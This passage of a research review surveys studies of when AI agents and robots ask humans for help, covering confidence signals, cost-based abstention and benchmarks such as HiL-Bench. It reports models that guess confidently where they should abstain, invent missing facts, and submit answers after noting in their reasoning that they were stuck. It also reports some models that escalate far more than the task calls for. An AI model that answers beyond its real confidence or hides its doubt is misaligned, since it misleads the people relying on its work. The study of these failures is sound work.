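In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) studied π0-FAST, a model that outputs each movement as a sequence of tokens, the small units that language models use for text. They measured the model's uncertainty about each token and trained a small neural network to recognize patterns that should trigger a request for help. One version learned from labels for every step, and another only from whether the whole attempt succeeded. They compared both with conformal prediction methods designed to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help.

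These are the results for a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, judged against a person's labels for each step:

| | Accuracy | Needed requests that it made | Its requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, labels for every step | 89% | 78% | 80% |
| Network, labels for whole attempts | 76% | 19% | 85% |
| Conformal prediction | 48% | 82% | 32% |

Conformal prediction met its target by asking for help very often, and about two thirds of its requests were unnecessary. Its uncertainty score barely separated good movements from bad ones, and the guarantee couldn't make up for that. The network trained with labels for every step did much better, but someone had to judge each step. The experiment measured whether the requests matched the labels, not whether a person's help would have saved the task.

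In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots help when they asked for it. Their system, R2-VLA, predicts how far the robot's next movement would be from an expert's, and asks for help when that difference is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, they ran complete tasks at many settings and counted the failures. They kept the settings with so few failures that luck was an unlikely explanation, then picked the one with the fewest requests for help.

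| Model | Success alone | Success with help | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The system met its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type. With π0-FAST, asking for help raised the success rate by 9.2 points. Asking equally often but at random moments gave 65.5%, which was 6.5 points lower than the system's rate, so most of the gain came from choosing when to ask. The system also saved the expert's corrections as examples, which raised success and reduced requests over time. Each update changed the robot's behavior, so the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold with new tasks.

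These robots still needed a lot of help. A person who has to supply half of the movements is close to controlling the robot directly. On the longest tasks, π0-FAST asked for help on 66% of steps and completed only 43% of the tasks. The "expert" was another trained program, not a person, so its help may also have been unreliable.

Neither study varied how serious a mistake would be. Karli and colleagues labelled a step as needing help if it didn't contribute to the task, and Liu and colleagues counted every failed task equally. Knocking over an empty cup and breaking a full glass would therefore have taught a robot the same thing about when to ask for help.

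*Assistron* (2026) comes closer to considering the consequences of mistakes. Its robot moves toward an object by itself, then gives the user joystick control when it is about to touch the object, a stage the paper calls a "high-stakes" bottleneck. But the robot hands over control before any physical interaction, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do, so it would need the user's help with a sponge as well as a glass.

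## Tests of language models' confidence and sensitivity to costs

KnowNo's robots met their targets because researchers first calibrated them on hundreds of similar cases. A general-purpose language model gets all kinds of requests, usually without similar cases for calibration. To follow the cost rule, it needs an estimate of its chance of being right and a threshold that suits the costs. Researchers have tested models on both, mostly with questions that have known answers.

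### Four confidence signals

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The simplest signal of its confidence is the probability of the tokens it produced, or the entropy at each step, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. But one answer can have many wordings. A model that would almost always advise against a deletion may split its probability among "no", "don't" and "that isn't safe", so each looks unlikely. KnowNo avoided this by having the model pick the letter of a multiple-choice option. Shaikh (2026) adds in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* that many commercial services return token probabilities only after the answer is complete, or not at all.

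A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text, so it isn't guaranteed to match the model's accuracy.

Another signal of a model's confidence is agreement among its repeated answers to the same question. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If an agent is asked ten times which files "the old backups" means and always picks the nightly copies, the entropy is 0. If it picks the nightly copies five times and another set five times, the entropy is 0.69. The method needs several runs per question and misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

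The fourth signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. Running a probe takes very little compute, but training one requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) combines several signals into one calibrated probability and applies Chow's rule to it.

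### How well the signals work

Early results were mixed. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and that larger models were better calibrated. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was sometimes more accurate than their token probabilities, but other researchers found that stated confidence worked poorly on new kinds of questions.

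A more recent example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In mid-2025, no reported score had reached 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. They gave wrong answers with very high confidence. The questions were extremely hard for the models of the time, so these results are weak evidence about the models' confidence on ordinary work.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a better result for Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model from Google. When the researchers grouped its answers by confidence, the error rate fell almost linearly as confidence rose (correlation −0.97). The model's confidence is therefore useful for ranking its answers, but this result doesn't show that the model is calibrated, and averaging within groups hides much of the variation between questions.

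Agreement works well even with only two answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four models 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, it abstained. These percentages follow from the published scores:

| | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
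|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For Gemini, the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The companies have since released stronger models, and Kalai and colleagues didn't set up the experiment to compare the four. With the check, each model still answered between 9% and 20% of the questions wrongly, and many of these must have been mistakes it made twice.

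### *Act or Escalate?*

A model may have a good confidence signal and still not use it when deciding whether to act. To test how models use such a signal separately from how good it is, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models an accuracy figure and observed what they did with it. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on the recorded decisions about hotel bookings, loans, films and Wikipedia comments.

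Each test had two turns. In the first, the language model read a case and a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. It then predicted what the person had decided. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

All eight models escalated less when the hint was more accurate, but they differed enormously in how often they escalated overall. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's results and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. They call this the model's implicit threshold. Chow's rule converts it into an implied cost of an error:

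| | Implicit threshold | An error costs as much as |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite cost fits |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The prompt didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts alone far more readily, and could not have predicted this from the models' size or design. Factors other than accuracy also affected escalation. In an extra test on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, every model tested escalated at least 68% of the time,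 and the hint made little difference.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint. If a model now escalated as often as it had with a hint of 90% accuracy, they inferred that it estimated its own accuracy at 90%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on Wikipedia comments.

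This indirect measure assumes that a model decides the same way with and without a hint. Some models' escalation rates also rose and fell irregularly as accuracy increased, which makes the conversion unreliable. These problems are less likely to account for the variation between tasks.

The next test stated a cost. The prompt told the model that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which sets the best threshold at 75%. The table shows how often two of the models made the right choice under that rule:

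| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no cost stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning, cost stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost helped Qwen substantially only when it could reason at length before choosing. GPT-5-mini improved without extra reasoning, though OpenAI doesn't let users turn the model's reasoning off completely.

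Finally, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that calculated the error rate from the accuracy in the hint, multiplied it by the cost ratio, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including the film ratings, which it had not seen in training, at cost ratios from 2 to 50.

However, the prompt gave the trained model the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time, mostly because the exact figure often doesn't matter. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to escalation, and at a ratio of 2, any of them leads to acting alone. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model chose correctly only 48% to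 68% of the time. So a small model can learn the cost rule from examples, but this didn't teach it to estimate its own accuracy.

### Responding to stated penalties

Other researchers have told models only the penalty for a wrong answer and left them to estimate their own accuracy. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models this way on Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. As the penalty rose, the models kept answering almost everything, even when the best policy was to abstain on most questions. Their decisions matched the best policy fairly well at penalties up to 5 but abruptly stopped matching it at 10. A model that ignores the penalty would be expected to show this pattern, because answering nearly everything is close to the best policy when penalties are low.

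Kalai and colleagues told four models how much credit they would get for abstaining, which set the confidence above which they should answer at 0%, 50%, 75% or 90%. The models abstained more as this threshold rose. With the 50% threshold, which is equivalent to losing one point for each error, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With the two higher thresholds, however, all four models had negative scores on the equivalent scale where errors lose points and abstaining scores zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at the 75% threshold means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

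The two studies reached different conclusions about whether models respond to penalties at all, perhaps because they used different models and questions. Both found that models answer far too often when errors are heavily penalized. Gemma 3 27B is a partial exception. Without instructions, it abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When the researchers gave it a confidence threshold for answering, it was moderately too cautious, because its confidence had to rise about 1.5 points to offset each one-point rise in the threshold.

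All of these tests state the costs as numbers. A developer who asks an agent to delete "the old backups" doesn't mention that a mistake would be 500 times as bad as being asked a question, so the agent has to work that out from the situation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold, and suggest that tests with unstated penalties could measure how well models judge the severity of an error. The tests above also don't vary whether anyone could undo a mistake.

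### Why scoring rewards guessing

One explanation for the excess of answers is the way developers score models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

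Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining has none, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to prefer a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

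Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, with nothing gained or lost by abstaining. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. This is Chow's rule again. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses one point and an error loses 1/(1 − t), so 1 − c/L equals t.

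Their 2026 paper shows how much the choice of score can matter. On the same factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time, wrong 20.8%, and abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to always guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%. It answered about 62 more questions per 100 and got only about six more right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

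OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on 63% of these questions and had a lower accuracy score, so the benchmark incentive to guess isn't decisive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies training on human ratings as another pressure toward guessing, because raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

Developers can change the training reward as well as the benchmark. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) trained models with a moderate reward for answering "I don't know". These models, especially the larger ones, gave significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. But with a fixed reward, a model learns a single confidence threshold, and an agent should be much more confident before deleting customer records than before deleting temporary files. One earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trained a separate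 model for each penalty for wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt gives.

### Questions that nobody could answer

Sometimes no definite answer is justified, so a model should abstain however low the stakes are. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks how much of a drug to give their dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Their benchmark contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary details, some rest on a false premise, and others have no known answer or ask about events after the model's training. The researchers created several of the datasets by deleting necessary information from ordinary mathematics and science problems.

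Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that avoids a definite answer, including a clarifying question, as an abstention. They used another language model to judge the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

The 20 models tested were from 2024 and early 2025. They abstained on almost all the questions in one set about unknown facts, but on almost none in a medical set with missing patient details. Model size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often when they should have.

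If rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, training a model that way should make it abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared two reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through problems at length, with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning models solved more problems but abstained 24% less on average. Some invented information missing from the problems. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that models' internal signals distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems even when the models failed to abstain.

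Letting one of the reasoning models reason more made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. With OpenAI's o1, more reasoning had mixed effects. But in *Act or Escalate?*, reasoning helped when the prompt supplied both an accuracy figure and a cost. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a given rule more than it helps the model detect that something is missing.

The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, so it shouldn't be taken as a measure of current reasoning models. A system prompt that described when to abstain also partly reduced the problem, making both kinds of model abstain more often with no significant increase in unnecessary abstentions.

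### Asking a stronger model partway through

The tests so far measure confidence before or after an answer. An agent could also track its confidence while it works and stop once success looks unlikely. Shaikh develops this idea for a small model that can hand a task to a larger one. The calculation is similar to the one for deferring to a human, although the larger model can't grant permission or say what the user wants.

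As the small model writes, the system updates its estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right. Let q be the larger model's accuracy, γ the cost of using it, L the cost of a wrong answer, and κ the cost of each token the small model still has to write. If the only alternative to handing over is to finish the answer, the small model should hand over when its estimated chance of success falls below

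q − γ/L + κ × (tokens left)/L.

The first two terms are the threshold for a fallible human, h − c/L. The third appears because finishing the answer also costs something.

This simple rule does not account for what the system would learn from the next few tokens. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model succeeded on 60% of tasks, but the rule's threshold began at 83%, so the rule handed over 62% of tasks after a single token. A better policy allowed for learning, in effect counting the quasi-option value of waiting, and kept the threshold below 10% until the last token, when it jumped to 75%. This policy got 96.0% of tasks right and handed over 40%, while the simple rule got 93.4% right and handed over 68%.

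Shaikh also proves that, under the simple rule, errors in the estimated chance of success add at most L times their average size to the expected cost. If a mistake costs $10,000 and the estimates are off by two percentage points on average, the extra cost is at most $200 per task. The most harmful errors are high estimates on tasks the system then fails. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system asked for help on 37% of tasks instead of 47%, although it needed more help.

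These figures come from a simulation in which the theory's assumptions mostly held by design. Shaikh's only test with real models used 257 short programming tasks and two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an old model. The smaller version solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. The system estimated the chance of success from the smaller model's token probabilities and handed the task to the larger model when the estimate fell below a constant threshold. The test therefore didn't cover the better policy from the simulation.

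The system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7% of tasks overall. Handing over the same share at random would have solved about 69%, so a little under half of the 12-point improvement came from choosing the right tasks. A system that let the smaller model finish every answer before deciding used 43% more tokens for about the same accuracy.

Shaikh reports that the system used slightly fewer tokens in total than the smaller model working alone. But this total counts tokens from both models equally, although the larger model has more than four times as many parameters and needs much more computation per token.

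The confidence signal was only moderately good. The estimate made at the end of an answer ranked a success above a failure 76% of the time, and the estimate made at the start did little better than chance. About a quarter to halfway through, some wrong answers had token probabilities that looked more confident than those of right answers. No threshold for handing over could prevent every failure, because the larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one got wrong.

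## Tests of agents that lack information

An agent may discover that it lacks information only after it has started a task, whereas a model answering an exam question can see the whole question from the start. For example, an agent might open a database and find seven columns that could each hold the "overall" rating. Researchers study this by deliberately leaving information out of tasks and measuring whether agents notice and ask for it.

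### How HiL-Bench plants its gaps

HiL-Bench, which the data company Scale AI released in April 2026, contains 300 tasks. Trinh and colleagues took half from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real repair jobs in large codebases, and half from BIRD, where a model answers questions by writing SQL database queries. Annotators planted 1,131 gaps in these tasks, three to five in each. Missing facts make up 42% of the gaps, requests with several reasonable readings 36%, and contradictions 22%. One request for statistics about northern California schools, for example, names schools in southern California.

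Trinh and colleagues tried to make the gaps impossible to guess or look up. They rejected any gap that an experienced developer would fill with a standard default, such as three retries after a failed connection. They kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information.

Most gaps in the information an agent needs become visible only while the agent is working. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about roughly 11% of the gaps in the query tasks when it had the task description but no access to the database, and about 61% when it had access.

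The agent can ask a simulated human questions at any point. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the stored answer, and otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". A question that covers two gaps gets an answer to only one, and a very broad question gets no answer.

### The Ask-F1 score

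Trinh and colleagues score the questions on two quantities. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent can't get a good Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each ask about a different gap. Its precision is 4/50 = 8% and its recall is 4/5 = 80%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%.

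But the score treats over-asking and under-asking alike, whatever the task. Suppose one agent asks four questions and finds four of the five gaps, while another asks ten and finds all five. The first scores 89% and the second 67%, although only the second can complete the task. Anyone who would lose more from a wrong result than from five needless questions would prefer the second agent.

### From full information to having to ask

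These scores are from April 2026. The first two columns of figures show the share of tasks that a model passed in at least one of three attempts, first when it was given all the answers and then when it had to ask for them.

| | All answers supplied | Has to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
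| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software repair** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

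Every model's score fell by more than 50 percentage points when it had to ask for missing information. Part of the drop comes from the rule that an agent must resolve every gap to pass. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in the query tasks. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four gaps in a typical task 14% of the time in one attempt, and 36% of the time in at least one of three attempts. It passed 39% of the query tasks, so missed questions can account for nearly all of its failures on them.

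On the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 but passed the most tasks, while GPT-5.4 had the second-highest Ask-F1 and passed the fewest. No model found more than about a third of the gaps in these tasks. Trinh and colleagues explain that models know a lot about ordinary software practice, so they can always make a plausible guess. Gaps are a little easier to notice when a query involves a company's own definitions.

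### How the model families fail

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and mostly acted on false beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a database column that, according to the notes supplied with the database, didn't exist in the production version. Access to a human barely changed how these models failed, because they seldom noticed that they needed one.

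Claude Opus 4.6 asked between four and five questions per task and used up to five times as many tokens as other models. It often explored at length without taking the decisive step. It also sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. This accounted for nine of the 20 query runs in which Claude had nobody to ask and the classifier found that it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. When a human was available, the figure was still eight in 20.

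Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per query task, many of them off target, but only 2.7 per software task. With a human available, it stalled much less often on queries, and its wrong tool calls fell from 19 to 14. Its other tool failures almost disappeared, so wrong calls rose from 38% to 82% of its tool failures. Trinh and colleagues conclude from this larger share that the model acted more but mostly wrongly, even though it made fewer wrong calls.

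### Newer models and coding products

Models released since then do much better. Trinh and colleagues' public ranking for the benchmark, as of December 5, 2026, lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%, Grok 4.7 at 76% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra has no entry. These scores appear to measure success in at least one of three attempts, which would overstate performance for users who need the first attempt to work.

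The ranking's scores aren't directly comparable with the paper's. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% in the ranking, while the paper's combined figure for both kinds of task is 24%, so something in the test or the set-up must have changed. The improvement within the ranking is still large, since GPT-5.4 scores only 10%. But two thirds of the tasks are public, so newer models may have trained on them or on similar ones.

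Missing information still seems to lower the newer models' scores a lot. As of October 22, 2026, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* lists Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon at 99% on a later version of SWE-Bench Pro, where the instructions are complete. On the December HiL-Bench ranking, they score 57% and 62%. The tasks and the surrounding software differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. In *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Some of these products discourage or block questions once coding has begun. When the researchers added a separate tool for asking questions and detailed instructions on when to use it, Codex rose to 53%, but Claude Code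 reached only 15%.

Codex responded most to forceful wording, such as a warning that it would fail the task if it didn't ask. Claude Code improved more when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from the existing code. Both instructions suit HiL-Bench, where every task has gaps that the code can't fill. They would produce many needless questions in everyday work, where some tasks are fully specified and the code often contains the answer.

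### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it earned up to one point in proportion to the share of the task's gaps it had asked about. The reward did not depend on whether it completed the task.

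Under this reward, a question that finds a new gap in a task with four gaps earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and one that doesn't loses 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. That threshold is the same whether a wrong guess would mislabel a chart or erase a table.

An earlier version of the paper, *HiL Bench*, gives the results on 30 unseen tasks of each kind:

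| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database queries | 18% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, software repair | 4% | 21% |
| Tasks passed, database queries | 11% | 24% |
| Tasks passed, software repair | 1% | 7% |

A model trained only on queries also asked better questions on software tasks, and the reverse was also true, though the gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues infer that the model learned a general skill of noticing gaps that it can't fill alone. The carry-over is weak evidence for this, because both kinds of task used the same simulated human and the same density of gaps, so the model may partly have learned that tasks of this sort always lack several pieces of information. The rise from 1% to 7% also amounts to only about two of the 30 tasks.

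### Gaps that an agent can sometimes fill

In ordinary work, many gaps have a sensible default. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) included such cases in *LHAW*. They removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. They then ran agents on the altered tasks to see how much each removal mattered. Of the 285 tasks they kept, the agents always failed without the missing information in 121, had mixed outcomes in 94, and reliably worked out what was missing in 70.

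On MCP-Atlas, they compared success in at least one of three attempts with and without a tool for asking a simulated user. These scores are from February 2026:

| | One item removed | With the tool | Two items removed | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |

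All three had solved every original task. With the tool, they did better when two items were missing than when one was. This may be because a larger gap is easier to notice, although the two groups contain different tasks. Another result from Pu and colleagues fits this explanation: replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could mislead agents more than deleting it, because they confidently assumed they knew which file it meant. By that reasoning, an instruction that refers to "the old backups" is more dangerous than one that obviously leaves out the detail.

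A benchmark also needs complete tasks, which lack no information, or an agent that always assumes something is missing will look better than it is. *CONTRA* (2026) uses ClarifyCodeBench, a set of programming tasks in which 419 lack a requirement and 80 are complete. Agents can ask up to five questions, and any question about a complete task lowers their precision. One of the methods it compares, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs from the same request, runs them on the same inputs and asks about differences in their behavior. This follows the logic of value of information because it ignores ambiguities that wouldn't change the program.

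*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests agents on larger projects built from scratch. The agent first questions a simulated client for as long as it likes, then closes the conversation and writes the software. Acceptance tests score the result, and a separate quiz checks what the agent learned about the requirements. The quiz helps distinguish failures caused by bad questions from those caused by bad programming. However, the agent can't ask the client about gaps it discovers while coding.

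### When in a task an answer still helps

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured how the value of an answer changes as work proceeds. They used 84 of the tasks that Pu and colleagues had made incomplete, but did not let the agents ask questions. Instead, they inserted the missing information at a fixed point as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." These points ranged from 10% to 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions.

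Their hypothesis was that an answer loses value as the agent commits itself. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depend on the missing fact, then

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

Suppose an answer at the start would raise an agent's chance of success by 40 percentage points. Once the agent has based half of its actions on a guess, the same answer can add at most 20 points. This calculation assumes that the agent can't redo those actions.

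The table shows success in at least one of three attempts, pooled over three or four models from late 2025:

| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Given from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, tool tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, software repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Rule or limit, software repair | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

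On the tool tasks, an agent had to learn its goal almost at once for the answer to help much, and by halfway the answer was nearly worthless. Gulati and colleagues' figures mostly contradict their summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On software repair, learning the goal at the 90% point still raised success from 46% to 71%. The clearest loss came from a late answer about the data source in tool tasks, and it amounts to about two cases out of 28.

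The results probably differ partly because an agent can rewrite a patch, so its early actions don't bind it as the formula assumes. The messages were also timed less precisely than the percentages suggest. With full instructions, an agent needed only one action for some repair tasks, so in those tasks all five messages arrived after the first action. An agent that started with the wrong approach could keep working long after the "90%" point.

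Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 office-work sessions each, and warned them in the prompt that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in only 3%. These rates are weak evidence about the quality of the questions, because the office tasks were so hard that agents often failed even with full instructions.

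### Limiting the number of questions

If each question takes up someone's attention, a developer could cap how many an agent asks. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested such interruption budgets in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (October 2026). Eight models handled 382 simulated requests from users who revealed their preferences only when asked. The requests covered shopping, airline bookings, retail orders and telephone service.

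Zhang and colleagues count each question as one unit of the user's attention, then add up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one if the agent could have avoided it. A clear question about a preference that only the user knows might count as 1.3 units. An equally clear request to confirm the user's only order might count as 2.1, because the agent could have looked that up. A language model decides how much to add. To check its ratings, two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher total more tiring 75% of the time. Question length predicted their judgments little better than chance.

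Without a limit, the agents earned an average task reward of 49.4 out of 100. Budgets had these effects:

| Questions allowed | Attention saved | Reward lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that agents with a budget kept 86% to 94% of their reward. The last column is more informative, because agents would still have earned about 35 points without asking any questions. Questions beyond the third added 1.8 points per unit of the user's attention, about half the average. A limit of three questions therefore suits a user who would give up two points of reward to save one unit of attention, but not one who cares mainly about the result.

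Softer limits worked less well. A prompt to ask sparingly saved only 16% of attention, and a filter based on Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method saved none. Adding a review step to the same budgets worked better. The step checked each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said, and it saved another 13% of attention with little loss of reward. Without that record, reviewing questions made the results slightly worse.

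The models differed greatly in how much they gained by asking. On the telephone tasks, GPT-4.1, a very old model, asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points. This fits OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the model as filling routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome.

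Still, over-asking wasn't the main problem in the shopping tasks, since agents with no limit on questions learned only 31% of the requirements shoppers had in mind. A question budget also doesn't account for stakes. Steps that company policy requires, such as a mandatory confirmation, don't count toward it, but every other question does. Once the agent uses up its budget, the system blocks further questions and the agent carries on, even if its next question would have been about a purchase the customer can't return.

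### What the simulated human leaves out

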